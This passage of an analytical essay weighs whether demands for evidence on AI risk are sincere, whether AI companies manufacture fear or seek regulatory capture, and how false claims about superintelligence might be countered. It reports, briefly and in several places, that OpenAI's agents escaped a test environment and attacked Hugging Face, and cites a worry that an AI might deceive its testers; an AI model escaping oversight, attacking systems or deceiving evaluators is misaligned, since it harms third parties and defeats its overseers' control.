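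Their better argument is that the existing evidence is lopsided. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about whether a model makes openly offensive remarks than about its subtler prejudices or its effects on society. Some tests meant to show whether AI is harmless mainly measure how capable it is. A government that acts only on the evidence it already has will therefore neglect whatever is hard to study, including anything that has never happened before.

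The defenders of evidence-based policy have a good argument too. The 17 researchers who called for a high standard of evidence in 2024 applied it to "highly committal policy", meaning rules that are costly or hard to undo. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent a fraction r of a possible loss L. If the loss has probability p, the rule is worth having when

p > C ÷ (r × L)

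A rule that is a tenth as burdensome is worth having when the risk it addresses is a tenth as likely. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents therefore takes much less evidence than forbidding them to train a model. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with the less burdensome rules, and they list 15 goals for laws that would help people find and study AI's risks. The two camps are closer on these rules than their language suggests, since the 17 researchers also asked for incident reporting and a registry, though they didn't say what regulators should do about either.

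Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimating such probabilities applies to p, and they're right that the surveys don't supply a reliable number. But AI Impacts points out that a government has to guess anyway, because leaving AI alone is also a bet on how dangerous it is. Since p is unknown, the sensible response is to start with rules worth having at almost any plausible value of it.

The best way to tell a fair demand for evidence from a stalling one is to ask whether the speaker says what evidence would be enough, and whether they help to collect it. The tobacco industry's research committee failed both tests. Narayanan and Kapoor do well on the second, because their essay asks governments to fund research on AI's risks and to monitor how AI fails in use. The 17 researchers do less well on the first. They proposed four milestones, including a classification of AI's risks, but Casper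 and colleagues complain that nobody could tell when the milestones had been reached, and that an existing database arguably met one already.

Governor Newsom's case shows why it's worth waiting to see what a speaker does next. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for an evidence-based approach, he could have been stalling. A year later he did what someone who wanted the evidence would do and signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz said in 2024 that he wanted to measure how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems, but he didn't say how much added risk would justify a new rule. It would be reasonable to ask him for a figure, and to ask whether he would support a law that only required companies to disclose what they know.

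The standard also has to be one that somebody could meet in time to prevent harm. A skeptic who will accept only an actual catastrophe as proof has set a useless standard. The speaker should also stick to the standard they set. If they said in 2024 that they would worry once AI agents broke out of a test environment, but ask for something else in 2026, they should explain why.

An honest person can fail this test, because many people who say "we need more evidence" have never thought about how much they would need. Failing it is a reason to give the demand less weight in deciding what to do, but it doesn't show that someone paid for the demand. People who warn of catastrophe should likewise say what evidence would make them worry less.

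## The charge that fear of AI is manufactured

Many critics, on both the left and the right, reverse the tobacco comparison and accuse AI companies of selling fear. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, David Sacks portrayed the panic about AI as a political ploy by the biggest companies and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Nine months earlier, O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* had called the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power".

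The critics disagree about what the companies gain. Some think that talk of danger advertises the product. Some think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Others expect frightened legislators to write rules that suit the leading companies, which would be regulatory capture. A company could be guilty of one of these without the others, or of all three even if the danger is real.

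### Danger as advertising

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) draws on the sociology of moral panics. In the classic pattern, the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn some marginal group for it, and governments respond with measures that outlast the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI reverses this pattern, because the alarm comes mainly from the executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it. They argue that saying a product could destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power" and therefore its market value. O’Sullivan applies the idea to investors, who may stop asking about ordinary profits if they believe a company is building "humanity's last invention". The charge dates back to at least 2023, when Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*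 dismissed such warnings as "glorified press releases".

In October 2026 Alexander gave three reasons to think these stories are false. He isn't neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about superintelligence.

One reason to doubt the charge is that experts with no company to promote worry as much as those inside the industry. Surveys of mostly academic researchers support this, as do the careers of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later gave a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Some of the critics' own writing also weakens the charge. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which is hostile to such fears, says they were revived in 2025 by *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, neither of which came from an AI company. O'Sullivan traces the idea from mathematicians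 of the 1950s and 1960s through the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By this account, the executives adopted a fear that other people had spent decades developing.

AI companies did not invent the fear, but they could still profit from repeating it, much as tobacco companies used sound research on asbestos.

Alexander also argues that the heads of AI companies were worried about AI before they had companies to run. In 2017, when Dario Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman kept asking Hedley how OpenAI could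 raise more money and win. Amodei was already proposing roughly what he proposes now, even though the colleague who cared most about business disliked it.

A sincere belief can still be useful to a company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may even have selected for the belief. Someone who thinks AI could end the world must also think it will be enormously powerful, which makes them more likely than most to start an AI company and persuade others to fund it.

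A long-held belief that AI is dangerous doesn't explain a recent change in policy, either. Amodei writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind in 2026, citing the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Those are good reasons, but his company was also in the lead by then, so the timing also fits the suspicion that he was acting in its interest.

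Alexander's last point is that the plot would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that says its product might kill everyone risks frightening its customers and attracting regulators. The critics can answer that the warnings are aimed at investors, and Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. But investors don't insist on a warning. Yann LeCun's company reached a value of $3 billion while he told everyone that there was nothing to worry about. Neither O'Sullivan nor Luccioni and LaCroix give figures to show that warnings have raised sales or valuations; they argue only from what a warning implies. The warnings may also serve as advertising, but that is a poor explanation for why companies make them.

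A listener who still suspects that the warnings are advertising can ignore what AI executives say and consider instead the arguments, which anyone can check, and the testimony of people like Bengio who have no AI to sell.

Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, makes the related complaint that companies "launder responsibility" by describing their tools as if they had wills of their own. OpenAI built the agents that hacked Hugging Face and ran the test they escaped from. Luccioni and LaCroix likewise object that talk of "rogue" agents presented a company's security failure as a quirk of its software. This is a fair criticism of a common way of talking, but it applies only partly to Amodei. He called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective", but he also urged every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own. In November he wrote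 that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Extinction as a distraction

Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, describes seven moves that technology companies use to avoid regulation. In the move he calls "Amplify", they issue vague statements about existential risk every few years, which keep journalists and politicians from thinking about facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. O'Sullivan's examples are the Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs and the moderators who look at horrifying material so that AI can learn to filter it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* attributes a similar view to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, who worry most about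 the concentration of economic and computing power. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

If talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, people who have just read about extinction should care less about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: extinction, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. In the first study,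 participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with no headlines:

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
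| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

"Uncertain" means that the change could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi accounted for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

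The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about 7% of the scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first study they slightly increased it. The only result that supports the distraction charge is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed the corrected threshold (p = 0.051). That alone is not enough reason to ignore it, but the larger third study used the same question and found no drop. People in every group of that study thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

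This is good evidence about individual readers, but most of the critics have a different concern. O'Sullivan and Mulgan are concerned with what newspapers print, what governments fund and which bills reach a vote. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. The experiment also asked every participant about immediate harms, which reminded them that these harms exist. A distracted public might care about algorithmic bias when a researcher raises it but otherwise never hear of it.

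The critics rely on examples to argue that extreme risks have distracted governments from present harms. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labor but reserved its most forceful obligations for large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce devoted mainly to extreme, hypothetical risks. Mulgan says the institute that came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park addresses a tiny fraction of AI's risks. These examples show that extreme risks got attention. To show distraction, O'Sullivan and Mulgan would have to name a measure against present harms that a government dropped or weakened because it was focused on extinction, and neither does. O'Sullivan concedes that the European Union's AI Act covers both present harms and extreme risks.

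The events of 2026 also fit the charge poorly. Warnings of extinction were louder than ever, and in the same year the energy, water and land that AI consumes became a major political issue. Luccioni and LaCroix, who believe that the panic pushes such questions aside, report that New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have temporarily halted data center construction. The two kinds of worry seem to have grown at the same time, although nobody can say how much more attention data centers would have received without the talk of extinction.

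Swoboda and colleagues add that companies also talk about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands. They also consider OpenAI's agreements that barred departing employees from making any criticism of the company. A company that wanted the public to focus on the risk of extinction would have had a reason to let its former employees talk about that risk.

### Regulatory capture

The capture charge is the most popular of the three, according to Alexander, and the hardest to dismiss. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a government approval system, and that he told the laboratories to slow down and stop asking for anything in return.

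Critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture, but not his conclusion that there should be fewer rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but wants someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Karpf likewise asks whether the industry should police itself.

The same questions apply to Sacks as to the people he accuses. According to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, he is a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI. Those investments don't make his accusation false. Liability works only if the company survives to pay, so a laboratory worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion.

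One way to test for capture is to ask who would bear the cost. Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
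3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In November Amodei added proposals for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. The likely costs follow from the proposals:

| Proposal | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to others |
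|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company | Some secrecy, which it has offered to give up first | The same, once a government requires it |
| Shared limits on the pace | The chance to pull further ahead | The chance to catch up fast, and for customers a longer wait for better models |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Time, just when a leader gains most from its lead | Nothing until a company has such a model |
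| Power to block training | Possibly its most valuable project | The same for any company near the front |

Suppose a laboratory needs six months to build each generation of models, and the rule adds a three-month wait. In three years the laboratory will build four generations instead of six. Two laboratories under the same rule lose equally, so whichever was ahead stays ahead. A competitor outside the rule, such as one in China, would still build six, so it could start two generations behind and catch up. The rule therefore protects Anthropic from American rivals but exposes it to foreign ones, which helps explain why Amodei wants the third step.

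Small companies would pay little if the rules applied only to the most advanced models, and Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. The companies most exposed to compliance costs are those rich enough to approach the frontier but not yet there. Luccioni and LaCroix say only that licenses, computing thresholds and compliance costs may favor the established laboratories "depending on how such measures are designed".

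A more serious suspicion is that the leading companies could gain as a group. Each spends enormous sums to keep up with the rest, so a shared limit could save them all money. If airlines agreed to fly fewer planes, a court would call them a cartel. Amodei admits that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging". He also says that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A policy can be good for the companies and still make everyone safer. But a company's support for a policy that preserves its commercial advantage is little evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

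Sacks's challenge is somewhat persuasive here too, because the one step Anthropic took alone, letting evaluators in, does not slow it down. The usual answer is that a laboratory that slowed down alone would only fall behind. That may be true, but it is also convenient to believe.

Few people outside the company have welcomed the newer proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception". Stanton reports that the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have joined calls for a bill, but the White House may resist it. If Anthropic frightened the public to get its own rules passed, it has not yet succeeded.

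### How a company can warn of danger and oppose rules

The best evidence that Anthropic puts its own interests first is a bill it wrote. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft the company had been showing to congressional offices. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The law would also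 override some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by two members of Congress. Hashim thought the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the laboratory, even if no single payment depends on the result.

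The draft bill seems to contradict what Anthropic had said in public. In June, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". A spokesperson said the bill represented that framework. The company could therefore claim to have kept its word, because it had measured the federal law against its own proposal, not against the state laws the bill would replace. Readers of the June statement could easily have missed the difference.

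Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only translated existing ideas into legal language, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when you circulate a bill, you are asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

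The episode supports Noah's suspicion better than Sacks's. If Anthropic wanted to crush smaller rivals, we would expect the draft bill to be full of expensive requirements, but the people who fear AI most were angry that it required too little. Their anger is also evidence against the idea that AI safety advocates are a front for the company.

OpenAI is the other well-documented case. Sam Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023, and the next year the company opposed SB 1047. Brockman called for safeguards while funding Leading the Future.

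Neither case requires anyone to be lying about the danger. A company can easily favor regulation in general and object to every actual rule, because a warning commits it to nothing, while a bill has deadlines and penalties. It may also back a weak federal law to prevent a strong one or to get rid of state laws. The people who write the essays are often not the people who lobby. Mulgan takes the harsher view that many technology leaders call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, a move he calls the "Feint". When AI companies warned of cyberattacks in August, the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar accusation, saying the companies had blocked regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

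Mulgan estimates that 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. These totals can't prove that companies' calls for regulation are insincere, because they don't separate lobbying for rules from lobbying against them. A better test is to ask a company that says it wants regulation which bill it supports, and compare that bill with existing law.

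### The money behind AI safety groups

Some critics extend the charge to nonprofits. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming incidents, charities subsidize journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

AI safety groups do have rich donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The field's largest regular funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. More recently, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit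 in the Public First network.

Some of these donors also have money in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. They would gain from rules that helped Anthropic and lose from rules that seriously slowed it, so their investments don't clearly explain their alarm. Their interest in the subject also began before Anthropic was founded that year. Mulgan lists Tallinn and Musk among those who met in Puerto Rico in 2015 to discuss the dangers of AI. But a donor who was sincere in 2015 can still have a conflict of interest in 2026, particularly if their charity funds the groups that inspect the company they invested in.

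The large gifts are mostly public, as Andreessen's are. But Public First's secrecy about its other donors deserves the same suspicion as secrecy on the other side. Subsidies to journalists deserve that suspicion too. Readers should know when a foundation that fears AI helps pay a reporter who covers AI, just as they should know that an influencer's post about China was an advertisement.

Much of the Foundation's case consists of associations. It objects that the head of METR, which tests AI models, has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Neither fact bears on whether METR's tests are sound. The loop the Foundation describes also can't account for the most alarming incident of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a business and didn't need a safety charity to know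 about it.

Anthropic's $40 million gift comes closest to manufactured doubt in reverse, because a company with a stake in the rules paid an organization that campaigns for them. Anthropic gave under its own name, and the group's election ads often didn't mention AI, as was also true of its opponents' ads. Buterin's much larger gift fits less well, because he made his fortune in cryptocurrency and had no leading AI laboratory to protect.

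## How to keep false claims about superintelligence from spreading

Both sides of the dispute over AI risk accuse each other of misleading the public, and a false claim can do harm whichever side it favors. In his second 2018 paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (published in *Information*), Baum proposed five ways to stop such claims from spreading and several ways to correct them afterwards. He put prevention first because people keep using information they know to be false.

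A correction has to compete with the claim it was meant to replace, because human memory keeps outdated information and only gradually loses access to it. Psychologists demonstrated this with a story about a fire. They told people that volatile chemicals had caused it, and later explained that there had been no such chemicals. When asked, people correctly said there were no chemicals, but they still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

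The case for prevention is stronger than the evidence for any particular method. Psychologists can test corrections in a laboratory, but prevention depends on careers, companies and newsrooms. Baum found few studies of it and admitted that this made his proposals more speculative.

No one should try to prevent every claim that may be false, either. Baum counted a claim as misinformation if it later turns out to be wrong, even if nobody can know that yet. Bostrom, for example, worries that a dangerous AI could trick its testers into thinking it is safe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects testers to catch such an AI while it is still too weak to deceive them. They can't both be right about the same system, but silencing either of them would hold back research that could settle the question. Baum's measures make sense only against claims that the available evidence already contradicts.

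### Brief people who have an audience

Baum's model was the training of television weather presenters. Many people hear about environmental science mainly from these presenters, but their expertise is in forecasting the next few days, not the climate of the next few decades. Meteorologists had also been more skeptical about global warming than most other earth scientists. Several programs therefore taught presenters climate science, in the hope that they would pass it on. According to his institute's summary of the paper, Baum saw most AI researchers in the same position, because reporters ask them about superintelligence though they specialize in something else.

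He gave no results for the weather programs, and the comparison is imperfect because their trainers could teach an established science, which doesn't exist for superintelligence. A briefing can cover which companies are trying to build it, what researchers say in surveys and what AI systems have recently done. If it also includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, it becomes advocacy, and the prominent person may repeat one side's guess as a fact.

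Baum also expected busy people to be hard to reach, and those already spreading false claims to be hard to persuade. He thought it might be more productive to approach people who had not made up their minds.

Since then, campaigners have often asked prominent people for their signatures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Baum wanted prominent people who could explain the subject accurately in an interview, and a signature shows only that someone supports the demand.

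### Make false claims costly to the people who make them

Baum suggested damaging the reputations of prominent people who won't change their minds. He relied partly on the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who had traced false claims about two American health reforms to the same writer, Betsy McCaughey. In the 1990s her claims about President Clinton's plan won praise and a National Magazine Award. When she attacked President Obama's plan, reporters criticized her heavily. Baum took this as a sign that a damaged reputation limits the spread of a claim. But the false story that Obama's plan would create "death panels" still became central to the debate, so the criticism came too late or did too little.

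A field experiment provides better evidence. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine US states into three groups before the November 2012 election. PolitiFact, which rates politicians' statements, had a local partner in each state.

- One group received three letters between August and October. The letters warned that a bad rating could hurt a legislator's reputation and chances of reelection, and included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire".
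- Another group received letters saying that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, with no mention of fact-checkers or consequences.
- The remaining legislators heard nothing.

The second kind of letter made no significant difference, so Nyhan and Reifler combined its recipients with the legislators who heard nothing:

| Outcome by Election Day | Warned | Not warned |
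|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the news media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warning seems to have cut public criticism of legislators' accuracy by about half, but that is a difference of only six people. If the warning had done nothing, about 11 of the roughly 390 warned legislators would have faced such criticism. The main statistical test gave p = 0.028, but it was one-sided, meaning it tested only for a reduction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone was not significant.

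The experiment counted how often somebody publicly challenged the legislators, and a politician can avoid a challenge by being vague as well as by being accurate. Baum's claim that the warned legislators were less likely to make false statements therefore goes beyond what the experiment measured.

In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) followed the public statements of 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one member who had said something incorrect the week before. The fact-checking organization Pagella Politica then published a check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter. The ten politicians made fewer incorrect statements for up to eight weeks afterwards, but they didn't make more correct ones. They appear instead to have spoken less or said more things that nobody could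 verify.

The same could easily happen with AI. If a fact-checker catches an executive misreporting a safety test, the executive may start saying instead that the company "takes safety seriously". The public hears fewer falsehoods, which is an improvement, but may come away with the same impression as before.

Baum's example was Steven Pinker, who had wrongly said that nobody was trying to build AGI. Because Pinker has a scholarly reputation to protect, Baum thought it might be productive to spread a message such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", a play on the title of his book *Enlightenment Now*. Later research suggests that Pinker was a poor choice of target. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) found in three studies about abortion that fact-checks could make people think less of political figures who had spread false claims, but only if those figures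 were not well known. Pinker is famous, but as an author, not a politician, so the result may not fully apply to him.

The slogan also gives the reader nothing to check. A critic who quotes the false statement and the evidence against it informs the audience and damages the speaker's reputation as much as the error deserves. A slogan can be used as easily against someone who has made no error, and it may frighten honest skeptics.

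Baum also warned that a developer who feels insulted may stop listening to safety advice, that the critic may look like an enemy of free speech, and that professional contrarians may enjoy the attention. He therefore recommended reputational penalties only in selected cases. He also mentioned a gentler version, the Pro-Truth Pledge, whose signers promise not to spread misinformation and to ask others to retract it, but the evidence that it worked was mostly anecdotal.

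### Press companies, including through their staff

Companies care about their reputations with customers, investors, governments and employees. Baum thought that if these groups demanded accurate messages about superintelligence, companies would supply them, even if only to look good. He pointed out that greenwashing can do some good, since an oil company that boasts about its solar panels may also tell its audience, correctly, that humans are warming the planet. But the company could also earn a better reputation than it deserves and escape scrutiny.

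He had more hope for employees, because Google's staff had just campaigned successfully against the company's part in Project Maven, a military AI program. AI company employees were still organizing in 2026, when nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

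The largest such effort is *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signers rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by August 2, when the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about it.

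*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes estimates that on the first evening the letter's signers made up about 10% of the staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Most employees didn't sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed, never saw the letter or feared for their jobs. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names from the public.

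The letter makes it harder for a lobbyist for Meta or OpenAI to tell a senator the falsehood that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI, because the company's own chief scientist has signed a statement calling it "a real risk". But the letter is weak evidence that employees can force a company to be honest. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Google staff who opposed Project Maven were fighting their employer, whereas the signers in July mostly had their employers' approval and didn't ask any company to correct a false statement.

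A joint letter can also obscure the facts it is supposed to convey. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, objected to the letter's opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and the engineers wouldn't begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was vague but thought this was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without sharing one view of the danger. The Decoder also noted that the signers don't agree with one another. So the public can learn from the letter that many insiders want a way to slow down, but not how dangerous they think AI is.

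Politicians can press companies too. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to work together to pace development. Like the employees, they asked more for safer conduct than for accurate statements.

### Steer reporters towards open questions

Journalists like to quote two sides, and the tobacco companies took advantage of this. Baum suggested giving reporters a dispute in which both sides have a case. On global warming, they could cover the merits of nuclear power or carbon taxes instead of whether humans are warming the planet. On superintelligence, they could ask how far governments should regulate it or what values its designers should give it. Reporters would still have a conflict to cover, and their audience would learn the basic facts.

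Some evidence suggests that reporters respond to this kind of encouragement. *Why do journalists fact-check?* (Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, 2016) describes a 2014 field experiment in which messages about the prestige and journalistic value of fact-checking led to more of it. Messages about readers' demand for it worked less well. PolitiFact's presence in a state had not made other newspapers there check more claims in 2012, so the practice didn't spread by example alone. But the experiment was about checking claims, and reporters may respond differently when choosing which debate to cover.

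The coverage of *Pacing the Frontier* gives an idea of what Baum had in mind. Axios presented "the other side" by describing what a slowdown might cost the economy and how it might help China, not by quoting someone who called the danger imaginary, so readers got a real disagreement about policy.

Asking reporters to stop covering a question can easily go too far. Scientists had settled that humans cause global warming before anyone proposed moving past that debate, but whether superintelligence would be dangerous is still an open question. A campaigner who persuades reporters to stop covering it has hidden a legitimate dispute. It is fairer to ask them to drop only settled questions, such as whether any company is trying to build superintelligence.

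### Sue companies that deceive the public

Baum expected the law to play only a small part. In the tobacco case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, the appeals court ruled ten years after the government filed suit. AI changes so fast that the facts in dispute might be out of date before a judge ruled on them. Claims about a future technology also can't be proved as rigorously as claims about cigarettes. He added that superintelligence, if built, might change the world so much that current legal systems no longer mattered.

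On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Within two weeks, a coalition of states was investigating the company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14, all but Arizona with Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), but California's Democratic attorney general followed in November.

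The October suits accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states say the company misled people into thinking the chatbot undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted industry-wide policies.

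California's suit is closer to Baum's subject. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. A court can compare the company's assurances with its records without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. The complaint even dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies" and blames the company's decisions.

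So prosecutors have avoided the problem of proof by suing over statements about existing products and tests. The further a suit moves from these, the harder it is to win. Idaho alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which would be very difficult to prove. Some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show that the models' aims match human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That would regulate how AI is built rather than remedy a false statement. A company that says superintelligence is 50 years away is giving an opinion, which a court is unlikely to treat as fraud.

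Baum's point about delay still holds. No court has yet ruled on these accusations, and the tobacco case took about seven years to reach its first verdict. At that pace, the October suits would reach theirs in 2033. A settlement could come sooner. In August, Meta ended a trial over social media addiction by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. But a settlement can change a product without establishing which of the company's statements were false.

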